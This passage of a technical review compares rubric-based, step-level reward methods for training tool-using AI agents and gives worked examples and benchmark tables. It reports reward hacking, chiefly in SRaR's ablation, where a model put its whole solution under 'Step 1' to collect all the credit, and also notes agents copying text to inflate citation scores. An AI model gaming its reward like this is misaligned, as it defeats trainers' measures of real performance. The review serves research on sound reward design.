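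Some items take several steps to meet, and the rule above rewards only the last one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also define a "backfilled" reward. Once the agent meets an item, the reward also goes to every earlier step at which the item was open, meaning that its prerequisites had been met but the item itself had not. Item 2 opens after step 1, so steps 2 and 3 both get its reward. Step 2, where the agent needlessly looked at `customers.csv`, gets as much credit for the summary as step 3, where the agent wrote it.

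Zhang and colleagues turn these rewards into advantages in three ways. The trajectory-level version adds up the weighted rewards in each turn, averages over turns and compares the result with the other attempts in the group. The turn-level version compares each turn with the same turn in the other attempts. The step-level version works item by item. If $b_c$ is the share of attempts in the group that met item $c$, and $\tilde r_{s,c}$ is the backfilled reward, the step's advantage for that item is

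$$A_{s,c} = \tilde r_{s,c} - b_c$$

and the step's overall advantage is the weighted average over the items open at that step. All three formulas allow for division by a standard deviation, as in ordinary GRPO, but CM2's training set-up replaces it with 1.

Take a group of four attempts at the feedback task. All four make the same four calls, including the look at the customer file. Two attempts meet every item and earn 1.0. A third writes a good summary but emails it to all customers, so it earns 0.7. The fourth misreports the comments and earns 0.3. The mean is 0.75, which gives the third attempt a trajectory-level advantage of −0.05. All four attempts met item 1, three met item 2 and two met item 3, so the values of $b_c$ are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The third attempt's steps then get these advantages:

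| Step in the third attempt | Trajectory-level | Step-level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Query the database | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2. Read the customer file | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 3. Write the summary | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 4. Email all customers | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The task has only one turn, so the turn-level advantage is also −0.05. If the user then asked for a shorter version, the second turn would get its own advantage.

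The step-level column is much more informative because it penalizes the email and credits the summary. The +0.25 for reading the customer file is an error in this attempt, but it should cancel out over many attempts. In the fourth attempt, where the summary was wrong, the same step gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, which offsets the +0.25 it gets in each of the other three. A step that doesn't affect success gains nothing on average, though it adds noise.

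### Fast learning, then collapse

Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with each of the three advantages and tracked its reward on held-out conversations. Step-level advantages gave the fastest early progress, followed by turn-level and then trajectory-level ones. But the step-level run also collapsed earliest and most severely, followed by the turn-level run, while the trajectory-level run kept improving. They therefore recommend rewards that are "sparse in assignment" and "dense in criteria", and used the trajectory-level version for their final model.

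They blame noise from the judge. Yes-or-no items reduce this noise but don't remove it, and finer credit assignment brings it into training more often. In the example above, suppose the judge wrongly decides that one of the two perfect attempts failed item 3. At the trajectory level, that attempt's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and its advantage from +0.25 to about +0.03, which is too low but still positive. At the step level, the advantage of its correct email changes from +0.50 to −0.25, so training discourages the agent from sending the email to the right people.

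Zhang and colleagues add that comparison within the group can amplify the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation can do that, but they set the divisor to 1, apparently in every run, so this part of the explanation doesn't fit their setup well.

The rest of the explanation is plausible but untested. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the step-level run with a better judge or describe what the collapsed agents were doing, though they suggest that step-level rewards may become usable once the judge is reliable enough. In the only related comparison, groups of 48 attempts consistently earned higher rewards than groups of 24. The researchers attribute this to later turns, which fewer attempts reach because failing a strict item ends the conversation.

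The final model performed far better than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate recorded conversations. It started from an open model with eight billion parameters. Reinforcement learning ran for 680 hours on 64 graphics processors. The table compares the final model's scores with those from two stages of supervised fine-tuning and with the judge's. The benchmarks are τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, two parts of the function-calling benchmark BFCL-V4, and ToolSandbox, which tests conversations that involve tools.

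| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, multi-turn | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first stage | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| Further imitation on the reinforcement-learning data | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Checklist rewards (CM2) | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge model | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it uses the same 8,000 conversations. CM2 beats it by about 8 points on τ²-Bench, 10 on the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4 and 13 on ToolSandbox. On ToolSandbox, CM2 also gains 12 points over the first stage. Training on a judge's verdicts can make an agent better than the judge at the same tasks. CM2 beats its judge on every benchmark except τ²-Bench, where conversations can be several times longer than those it trained on.

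These gains are improvements of reinforcement learning over imitation. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model with the same algorithm using a single overall rating from the same judge as the reward, so the table can't show how much the checklist contributed.

### Redistributing one advantage over the steps

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, also judge finely, but they derive step credit from the trajectory-level advantage instead of computing it separately. Their judge reads the finished attempt once. For each item it returns "pass", "fail" or "not applicable", and it cites the steps responsible. With $p$ passes and $f$ fails, the attempt's reward is

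$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

GRPO compares this with the rest of the group and produces the usual advantage $A$. DRACO then divides $A$ among the steps. The quality of step $j$ is the share of passes among the $p_j + f_j$ verdicts that cite it:

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j+f_j}$$

A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. If $A$ is positive or zero, each step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, so good steps get most of the reinforcement. If $A$ is negative, the weight is $1-Q_j$, so bad steps get most of the suppression. For a step of $n_j$ tokens in an attempt whose steps contain $N$ tokens altogether, every token gets the advantage

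$$a_j = A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

In a short attempt at the feedback task, the agent queries the database, saves a brief summary and emails it to all customers. The judge passes an item about the query and one about the summary (the main complaint is right). It fails another item about the summary (the number of comments is missing) and the item about the recipient. The reward is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. The advantage might be +1 if the other attempts scored lower, or −1 if they scored higher.

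| Step | Tokens | Quality | Advantage per token if $A=+1$ | Advantage per token if $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the database | 100 | 1 | +1.33 | 0 |
| Save the summary | 50 | 0.5 | +1.33 | −1.33 |
| Email all customers | 50 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |

In the positive case, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. The query's tokens each get 200 × 1 / (100 × 1.5) = 1.33, and the summary's each get 200 × 0.5 / (50 × 1.5) = 1.33. These are equal because the query has twice the summary's weight and twice as many tokens. Multiplying each advantage by its number of tokens gives 133 + 67 + 0 = 200, the same total as in plain GRPO, where all 200 tokens get +1. In the negative case, the total is −200.

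The rule keeps an attempt's total advantage fixed and never gives a step an advantage of the opposite sign to the attempt's. A mistaken verdict can therefore move credit to the wrong step, but it can't make training discourage a step in an attempt that did better than average. The same limit applies when the judge is right. If the attempt above beats its group's average, the email to all customers gets an advantage of 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The agent learns to avoid that call only from attempts that score below average.

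An attempt can fail most of its items and still be reinforced if it scores above its group's average. Gandhi and colleagues trace an attempt from their own training in which three of five items failed, for a reward of −0.2, but the rest of the group did worse. The judge had passed one broad item and cited the first six steps for it. Steps 1 and 2 had no other citations, so this one verdict set their quality to 1, and they got three times as much reinforcement as the two weakest steps. It is fairly typical for a step's quality to depend on so few verdicts, since half of all steps have at most one citation.

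The rule also works only if an attempt passes some items and fails others. If the judge passes every item, all steps have the same quality and the rule can't favour any of them. The rule couldn't distinguish between steps in about 48% of attempts, because either the verdicts were unanimous or no items were left to score after DRACO dropped those that every attempt in the group had passed.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which agents complete everyday tasks by writing code. Each step is one block of code, which can contain several tool calls. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks, with GPT-5.4 as judge and six attempts per group. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The harder AppWorld tasks involve apps the agent didn't use in training, and it wasn't trained on the banking tasks from τ-bench.

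| Training signal | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench, banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| AppWorld's own tests (pass or fail) | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Rubric, same advantage for every step | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Rubric with step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

The last two rows use rubrics that the judge wrote during training. With a fixed rubric, step credit made much less difference. Each score is the average for the last three saved versions of a model, but each row comes from only one training run, so chance differences in training could explain some of the gaps. Even random rewards raised the normal score to 74.0.

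Step credit improved all three scores, by 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points. It also seems to have made early training more stable. Without it, the share of attempts that ended with a submitted answer swung widely for about 30 updates and at times fell below 30%. With step credit, the agent settled into submitting answers within about 40 updates. The opposite happened in CM2.

It's less clear that the judge's citations caused the improvement. Besides favouring good steps, DRACO's formula gives steps of equal quality the same total weight whatever their length. If all three steps in the example had quality 1, their tokens would get +0.67, +1.33 and +1.33, whereas plain GRPO would give every token +1. Tokens in short steps therefore get a stronger signal even when the judge rates all the steps equally. The comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of this length adjustment from the effect of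 the judge's citations. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether credit went to the right steps, and that a rule that credits the wrong ones could still improve a model.

### Comparing the same step across attempts

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SRaR, a method that adds credit for individual steps to an ordinary outcome reward. It is for mathematics problems with known answers, and the model writes its solution under numbered step headings. GPT-5 prepares a rubric for each problem, with items for expected steps, common mistakes and optional insights. The judge decides whether each item applies to the solution and names the step it belongs to.

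Items add to or subtract from the raw score of their step. Expected steps share a budget of +0.8, mistakes −1.0 and insights +1.0. SRaR then compares step 1 with step 1 of the other attempts, step 2 with step 2, and so on. If $r_i$ is the outcome reward of attempt $i$ and $d_{k,i}$ is the raw score of its step $k$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(d_k)}{\operatorname{std}(d_k)}$$

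Suppose two of four attempts reach the right answer, so the first term is +1 for them and −1 for the others. If two of the four have a good second step, the second term is +1 for those two and −1 for the others. A good second step then gets −1 + 1 = 0 in a failed attempt and +2 in a successful one. If good second steps are rare, the second term can exceed 1 and outweigh the first. Unlike DRACO, SRaR can therefore reinforce a good step in a failed attempt and suppress a bad one in a successful attempt.

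Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using the same rubrics and judge for both. With an eight-billion-parameter model, SRaR's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for the other method. With a larger model, the averages were 75.8% and 73.1%. SRaR also did better on all four code generation benchmarks, but by only 0.2 to 1.5 points.

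In one ablation, removing the comparison of each step across attempts caused another collapse. Average accuracy fell to 56.8%, not far above the untrained model's 53.0%. Items that every attempt met now earned credit every time, and the model began putting its whole solution under "Step 1" to collect all the credit at once. The judge and rubrics were the same as in the successful run, so the collapse came from the exploitable reward rather than a noisier judge. Merging the outcome and rubric terms into one score before assigning it to steps lowered accuracy by only half a point.

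SRaR also worked with a weak judge. Two of its authors checked 664 of the usual judge's verdicts and agreed with 89% of them. Where both they and the judge gave a step number, the numbers matched 81% of the time. When Xie and colleagues replaced this judge with a four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was still 71.0%, higher than with *Rubrics as Rewards*. So an imperfect judge of steps does not by itself cause a collapse, at least when it is combined with a reliable outcome reward.

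Xie and colleagues haven't tested SRaR on tool use, and it may not transfer easily. Solutions to their benchmark problems averaged between 1.6 and 3.6 steps, far fewer than most agents take. Matching steps by number also assumes that steps with the same number do roughly the same job in every attempt. In the feedback task, one agent might open the customer file in its second step while another writes the summary, so comparing those steps would reveal little about how well either agent did its step.

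### Step scores as a supplement to the attempt's score

SeekJudge, the judge for agents that operate a computer, gives each step a score between −0.15 and +0.15 according to its class. Wan and colleagues feed these scores into training in two ways. In what they call the weak form, the average step score supplements the score of the whole attempt. For attempt $i$ with $N_i$ steps, the reward is

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

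Every step of the attempt then gets the same advantage, as in plain GRPO. Averaging the step scores prevents an agent from raising its reward just by taking more steps. Suppose the agent queries the database (neutral, 0), opens the customer file needlessly (off path, −0.05), writes a good summary (milestone, +0.15) and emails it to all customers (wrong action, −0.15). The average is −0.0125, so the step scores lower the reward by only 0.025. If the agent had skipped the customer file and sent the email to the team instead (another milestone), the average would be 0.1 and the reward would rise by 0.2.

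The strong form also adds twice each step's score to that step's reward. In the attempt with the misdirected email, the reward is $R_i + 0.3$ for the summary and $R_i - 0.3$ for the email. GRPO then compares all steps across all attempts in the group.

Wan and colleagues trained two open models on three parts of OSWorld, a computer-use test scored by programmed rules. Training with the weak form as the reward gave average success on held-out tasks 3.3 points higher than training with the rules themselves, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. This is surprising because the same rules scored the held-out tasks. Training on the rules produced the highest success on the training tasks, but each part had only 12 to 24 of these, and the skill carried over less well to new tasks.

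Most of that margin may come from the judge's score for the attempt and not from the step scores. For one model on one part of the test, success was 30.4% with the rules, 35.9% with a pass-or-fail verdict from SeekJudge, 33.6% with its continuous score, and 38.8% after adding the step scores. Repeated runs varied by about two points, so the last gain is encouraging but uncertain. The judge also wasn't fully independent of the rules, because Wan and colleagues used about 1,000 attempts labelled by the rules to set how the training score combines five of SeekJudge's seven ratings. A version that had not used those labels still beat the rules by 6.1 points in the same comparison.

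The strong form brought no consistent gain over the weak one. The success rate changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 points for one model and by −4.9, −4.6 and +10.3 for the other. The two largest changes come from the part of the test set with only 12 tasks, where one task is worth more than eight points. On average, the strong form was 3.4 points worse for the first model and about the same for the second. SeekJudge misses or wrongly flags many errors, so it isn't surprising that using its verdicts on individual steps so directly didn't help.

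### Why did step credit fail in CM2 and help in DRACO?

The four methods differ in so many ways that their results don't amount to a controlled comparison.

| | CM2, step-level | DRACO | SRaR | SeekJudge, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge decides | After every step | Once, at the end | Once, at the end | Once, at the end |
| Judge | 3 billion active parameters | GPT-5.4 | 20 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
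| Can a step's advantage have the opposite sign to the attempt's? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for a known answer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Result, compared with one advantage per attempt | Faster start, then collapse | 0.7 to 3.2 points better | 2.8 to 3.6 points better in mathematics | No consistent gain |

Judge noise could explain the difference between CM2 and DRACO. CM2 asked a small judge about each item after every step, so a turn with five items and ten steps could require 50 verdicts, and any wrong "met" would credit the wrong step. DRACO used a much stronger judge, which decided on each item once, after seeing how the attempt ended. But Gandhi and colleagues also ran DRACO with the 27-billion-parameter agent judging its own attempts. This judge passed about 30% of the items that GPT-5.4 had failed, at least when it made a single quick judgment. Training still raised the agent's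 completion rate on normal AppWorld tasks from 69.4% to 81.1%. That judge was probably still better than CM2's, so the result weakens the noise explanation without ruling it out.

DRACO's limits on step credit offer another explanation. In CM2, one wrong verdict can reverse the advantage of a correct step. DRACO can only redistribute a fixed amount of credit within an attempt, and in about half of the attempts it had no basis for preferring one step to another. SRaR doesn't prevent a step's credit from changing sign, but it still trained well, perhaps because its reliable outcome reward kept most of the signal correct.

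The collapse may also have been unrelated to noise. In SRaR's failed run, the model ruined its own training by exploiting the way a rule distributed credit. The same exploit wouldn't work in CM2, where an item that every attempt meets earns nothing at the step level, but the agent may have found a different one. The length of training could matter too. DRACO ran for 100 updates and trained only a small set of added parameters. Step-level rewards also looked best in CM2 at first, so a longer DRACO run might have developed problems later.

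Separating these explanations would require changing one thing at a time. Running CM2's step-level version with a stronger judge would test the noise explanation, and applying DRACO's formula to CM2's verdicts would test whether the limits on credit prevent a collapse. DRACO also needs a control in which the cited steps are random. If the control did as well as the original, the 3.2-point gain would come from how the formula weights short and long steps, not from the judge's ability to identify good steps.

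## Should the rubric be fixed or written for each task?

Step credit helped DRACO much less with a fixed rubric than with criteria written during training, so how well a credit rule works depends partly on where the criteria come from.

A rubric can cover every task in training, a single step, or something in between. The table gives an invented criterion for the feedback task at each level.

| What the rubric covers | Example criterion |
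|---|---|
| Every task | The arguments of each call fit the user's request |
| One type of skill, such as sending a file | The recipients are exactly the people the user named |
| One task | The summary goes to the team and nobody else |
| One group of attempts at a task | The agent fetches all 212 comments (one attempt stopped after the first 50) |
| One step | The query asks for last month's comments, including their text |

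Wang and colleagues use the same ten-item list for every call to every tool. CM2 has a separate checklist for each turn of each conversation, DRACO writes one rubric per group of attempts, and ARCO writes one per step. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each prompt from a shared template, with one section that varies by type of task.

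A task-specific rubric can stay the same throughout training, as CM2's checklists do. Trainers can also revise a general rubric as the agent improves. Many experiments change both how specific the rubric is and whether it is revised during training, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### A library of skills

*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) uses one scoring list for each type of skill. A model first splits recorded attempts into subgoals and names the main skill that each one requires. A clustering algorithm then groups similar subgoals, and each group gets a description called a skill prototype. The prototype covers when the skill applies, how it usually works, what earns each score from 0 to 3, and which mistakes are common.

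One prototype covers drawing a conclusion from known limits in mathematics. A rigorous conclusion scores 3, a correct one with a minor slip scores 2, one with a major gap in the logic scores 1, and a wrong or premature one scores 0. One listed mistake, which scores 2, is stopping at "c is less than 44.75" when c has to be a whole number and the conclusion should be "c is at most 44". A prototype for sending files could similarly list "the mailing list is wider than the user asked for", with a score of 0, and would apply to every task in which the agent sends a file.

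The library began with 472 prototypes for tool use and 418 for mathematics. The researchers repeated the clustering with new attempts every 1,000 training steps, and the library eventually grew to 503 and 424. During training, a small model called the router splits each attempt into subgoals and finds the matching prototypes. It chose the right prototype 98.6% of the time on held-out data. GPT-5-mini then scores the subgoals. The weighted average of these scores makes up 30% of the reward, and the final answer makes up the other 70%.

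Jiang and Ferraro compared SCRIBE with a baseline in which the same judge scored individual steps without the prototypes. The table gives scores on BFCL-V4, the function-calling benchmark.

| Agent | Untrained | Step-level judge, no prototypes | SCRIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, overall | 33.0 | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, multi-turn tasks | 19.4 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overall | 21.5 | 24.8 | 30.8 |

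SCRIBE did better than the baseline with both agents, but it graded subgoals while the baseline graded steps, so the criteria may not explain the whole gain. The comparison also has no version with one general list for all subgoals, so it can't show whether 500 lists are better than one.

The result also depended heavily on the weight of the subgoal scores. Qwen3-4B's overall score was 51.3 when they made up 30% of the reward, but 33.3 at 10%, about the same as without training. It was 36.1 at 50% and 29.9 at 70%. The drop at 10% is surprising because the final answer still supplied 90% of the reward. Jiang and Ferraro tried these weights only for SCRIBE, so another weight might have helped the baseline too.

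### Fixed criteria at every step

ARCO provides a more direct test. Tian and colleagues replaced its generated criteria with three fixed ones for each dataset and applied them to every search and final answer. The table shows the trained agents' scores, measured by either exact match with the known answer or F1, which here gives partial credit for words shared with it.

| Dataset | Agent | Measure | Fixed criteria | Generated criteria |
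|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | Exact match | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B | Exact match | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-4B | Exact match | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.2-3B | F1 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | F1 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| MuSiQue | Llama-3.2-3B | F1 | 29.1 | 29.7 |

Only the first gap is large. The other two gaps in exact matches are each 1.4 points, or seven questions out of 500. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, the fixed criteria did worse than no written criteria, which gave 39.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, they did better than none (63.8% against 62.4%).

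These agents could only search or answer, so three criteria may cover most of the ways they can fail. An agent with dozens of tools can fail in many more ways.

### How DRACO writes its criteria

AppWorld is closer to that situation, with 457 functions to call. For each group of six attempts at a task, GPT-5.4 builds a rubric in Gandhi and colleagues' method as follows:

1. It reads the agent's instructions and the task, and proposes up to 15 criteria.
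2. It reads each attempt and proposes more criteria, concentrating on what the agent got wrong or left out.
3. It merges the proposals into one list of at most 24, removing duplicates and any criterion that all six attempts would pass.
4. It scores every attempt on the merged list.

The program then drops any item that no attempt failed. If every item applies to every attempt, this last step doesn't change the attempts' advantages. Suppose there are $n$ items and attempt $i$ fails $f_i$ of them. Its reward is

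$$R_i = \frac{(n-f_i)-f_i}{n} = 1-\frac{2f_i}{n}$$

Dropping items that every attempt passed makes $n$ smaller, which increases all differences between rewards by the same factor. GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Dropping them does affect step credit, because a step no longer gains quality from a criterion that every attempt met.

The resulting criteria are very specific. When the task is to follow all the artists of indie songs in the user's own Spotify playlists, the criteria include identifying the indie songs correctly and using only the user's own playlists. Another task is to accept payment requests from friends and coworkers, and one of its criteria requires the agent to approve all eligible requests and no others. Over 99 training steps, the judge used 6,245 distinct criteria, 84% of which it wrote for only one task.

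Gandhi and colleagues also prepared a fixed rubric for comparison. They sampled 720 attempts by the untrained agent, had GPT-5.4 propose criteria for each task, and reduced these to 21 general ones, such as "Fetches complete data", "Targets exact items" and "Verifies action outcome". The untrained agent did worst on "Protects secret values", which forbids printing passwords and access tokens, failing it 82% of the time. It failed "Uses allowed tools only" 3% of the time.

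The agent's pass rate on the fixed rubric reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training updates and stayed there, so GRPO had few differences in score to compare. The agent still had plenty to learn, since it later failed nearly one in five normal test tasks. With generated criteria, the average pass rate was 67% without step credit and 74% with it.

High pass rates also disable DRACO's step credit. With the fixed rubric, the credit rule couldn't distinguish between steps in 76% of attempts overall and 92% by the last quarter of training. With generated rubrics, this happened in 48% of attempts.

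The next table compares all four combinations. "All three" measures consistency as the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in all three test runs.

| Rubric | Step credit | Normal, average | Normal, all three | Harder, average | Harder, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 81.1 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 45.6 |
| Fixed | Yes | 81.9 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 41.9 |
| Generated | No | 82.1 | 66.3 | 59.3 | 42.5 |
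| Generated | Yes | 85.3 | 72.8 | 61.5 | 43.9 |

On normal tasks, generated criteria alone added 1.0 point, step credit alone added 0.8, and the two together added 4.2. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' explanation that step credit needs criteria specific enough to identify particular steps.

On the harder tasks, which involve unfamiliar apps, however, the simplest method, a fixed rubric without step credit, produced the most consistent agent. Adding step credit to the fixed rubric lowered consistency by 3.7 points, whereas adding it to generated rubrics raised consistency by 1.4. Perhaps general criteria such as "Verifies action outcome" teach the agent habits that carry over to new apps, while task-specific criteria, such as those about playlists, don't. But each row comes from a single training run, so the differences could also be due to chance.

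The experiment also doesn't show why generated rubrics helped on the normal tasks. Unlike the fixed rubric, they were specific to each task and changed during training. Testing rubrics written once for each task, before training, would separate the two effects, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't do this.

### Better criteria or newer ones?

Experiments on written answers separate these effects more clearly. *AMARIS* (2026) compares revising rubrics throughout training with using frozen ones, either the initial rubrics or those reached by the end of a full run. When each question had its own rubric, revising them during training beat the frozen initial rubrics by 1.7 to 2.3 points on four benchmarks, but beat the frozen final rubrics by only 0.1 to 0.4 points on five.

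Most of the benefit therefore came from better criteria rather than from changing them during the run. A trainer could reuse the final rubrics for another model, although finding them took a complete training run. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, supports this. Starting from the same saved models, the researchers trained one copy with the original shared rubric and another with a revised one. The revised rubric's lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20, even though neither rubric changed during those steps.

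Other results suggest that old criteria do become less useful. In *SERPO* (2026), turning off rubric revision lowered the HealthBench score by roughly 12–13%, and answers grew to 2.29 times their original length. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) found that a fixed rubric covered fewer and fewer of an agent's current failures, though the paper improved only the agent's harness (the software around the model) and did not train the model.

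*ARES* (2026) tests how much it helps to write a rubric for each question. Training with a judge that had no rubric gave an average score of 49.5. A general list with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity raised it to 51.8, and question-specific rubrics raised it to 52.7. The general list provided about 70% of the gain, and it did better than the specific rubrics on HealthBench and WritingBench. Tool calls may benefit more from specific criteria, since whether a call is right depends heavily on the task, but this was not tested in any of these experiments.

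### Adding criteria during training

A rubric can also keep its original items and gain new ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with rubrics written by people, with about 10 items for general questions and 18 for expert ones. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current model with eight from an earlier version. It then writes about eight new items based on differences that the rubric doesn't cover.

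In one example, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only item requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets full marks, and so does one that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers reveals a flaw and a strength that the rubric's author didn't think of.

Rezaei and colleagues motivate this with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause. Let $g_U$ be the training update under the complete set of true criteria, $g_R$ the update under the actual rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. For a model $\pi_\theta$ that writes response $o$ to prompt $x$,

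$$\|g_U-g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid x)\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

Each missing item changes the reward by at most its own weight, so the error in the reward can't exceed the total missing weight. One important missing item can therefore distort the reward as much as many minor ones. The bound assumes that the existing items have the right weights, and it doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad criterion.

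Adding criteria during training improved Qwen2.5-7B's results by up to 8% over using the human-written items alone. This is good evidence that added criteria can help even when people wrote the original rubric, though the model only answered questions and didn't use tools.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to an agent that searches for sources and writes reports. Before training, a model searches the web for each question and writes rubric items that stay in use throughout training. As training proceeds, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's attempts and adds items that reward strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover or penalise bad habits, such as copying passages word for word to improve the citation score.

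To keep the list short, the program removes added items on which all attempts score the same. It keeps only the remaining items whose scores vary most. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain comes from the whole training stage, including separate rewards for searching and citing, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of changing the rubric. The judge scored only the final reports, not the tool calls.

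*RuACT* (2026) found that 61% of the times an item was applied to a question, it gave no training signal, because either every response met it or none did. When every response meets an item, the method splits it into narrower items, keeps those that distinguish between responses, and divides the original weight among them. This makes the old item useful again while keeping the original objective. For example, "the summary is accurate" might become separate items about the number of comments, the main complaint and the dates, with the same total weight on accuracy.

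### What fixed rubrics do better

A person can read 21 criteria in a few minutes and correct any bad ones before training, but nobody is likely to read all 6,245 of DRACO's. Fixed criteria also make scores comparable over time, since a rise from 70% to 75% means little if the criteria have changed. Gandhi and colleagues used the fixed rubric to score their agent's attempts against a constant standard, and it passed 91.3%.

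Researchers can also test a fixed rubric against experts' judgments before training with it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewrites from an agent that rewrites search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria (intent, names and numbers, specificity, and form), each with a fixed weight and a score of 0, 1 or 2. They then checked that a judge using these criteria ranked rewrites in the order the experts preferred.

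Combined with an automatic measure of search quality, this rubric gave different rewards within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Graded scores can therefore make identical rewards less common without new criteria. The trained agent also found relevant documents more often, improving by up to 6% on one measure.

However, expert or official criteria aren't always the best training signal. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained the same model with benchmarks' own criteria and with criteria written by other models. Training with GPT-5's criteria produced the highest scores on two research benchmarks.

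For safety, the main advantage of a fixed rubric is that its items stay the same from task to task, whereas a model writing a new rubric often leaves out things that people consider important. *RubricBench* (2026) compares generated rubrics with human ones, and the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even though it started from general criteria that people had chosen. In one case, the user asked for code to "handle all cases", which was impossible. The human rubric required the response to admit this, but the generated one checked for things like specific software libraries and so favoured a response that misleadingly appeared complete.

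A rubric written by a model can omit a requirement even when the model identified it. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) studies rubrics that models write from source documents. The models found many of the relevant requirements, but a ranking method dropped a large share of them when choosing which to keep in a short rubric. The size of the loss is uncertain because a model judged which criteria matched, and no people checked its decisions.

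DRACO offers evidence for both fixed and per-task rubrics. Its generator repeatedly wrote criteria against exposing secrets, in seven different wordings, without being given the fixed rubric. But its instructions tell it to leave out basic rules that almost every attempt follows, such as "stays within allowed tools", unless breaking them is a realistic failure for that task. This makes sense for finding differences between attempts, but a rare violation could go unpunished if the generator didn't expect or notice it.

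The criteria a generator writes also vary. When GPT-5.4 wrote criteria for two different attempts at the same task, one set covered only 43% of the other. The agent's own model, Qwen3.6-27B, covered just 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria, although it agreed with 89% of GPT-5.4's verdicts when both used the same criteria. Applying a rubric seems much easier than writing one. Training the generator as well can make it worse over time. In one version of *EvoLM* (2026), the share of rubrics in a valid format fell from above 85% to 23% by step 1,000, while a reward for correct formatting kept it at 99%.

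Fixed rubrics also cost less. DRACO needs about 20 judge calls for each group of six attempts: one to propose criteria from the task, six to propose more from the attempts, one to merge them, six to score the attempts, and six to assign credit to steps. A fixed rubric without step credit needs only the six scoring calls. With GPT-5.4 as judge, 100 training steps of DRACO cost $1,607 in judge calls.

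But a fixed rubric protects only against the harms its authors thought of. None of DRACO's 21 fixed criteria clearly forbids opening personal data that the task doesn't require. An agent that needlessly read `customers.csv` could pass all of them as long as it didn't print any passwords.

### A fixed safety core with additions

A compromise is to put the same short list of safety items in every rubric and have a model add items for each task. For the feedback task, the shared items might forbid sending data to anyone the user didn't name, opening files the task doesn't need, and deleting records without a request. The added items might cover the date range of the query and the most frequent complaint.

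The core items must keep their influence on the score as the model adds others. Suppose all items have equal weight, and the agent fails one of three core items by emailing all customers. It loses one-sixth of the total score if the model has added three items, but only one-twelfth if the model has added nine. Giving the core half of the total weight would keep the penalty at one-sixth however many items the model adds. If the core items were strict, failing one would set the whole score to zero.

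The core also needs protection from pruning. If every attempt in one group emailed the right people, a rule like the one in DR Tulu would remove an added item about recipients. A later attempt that emailed all customers would then lose no reward for doing so unless the model wrote the item again. DR Tulu's permanent items avoid this problem, but a model writes them separately for each question, and they aren't specifically about safety.

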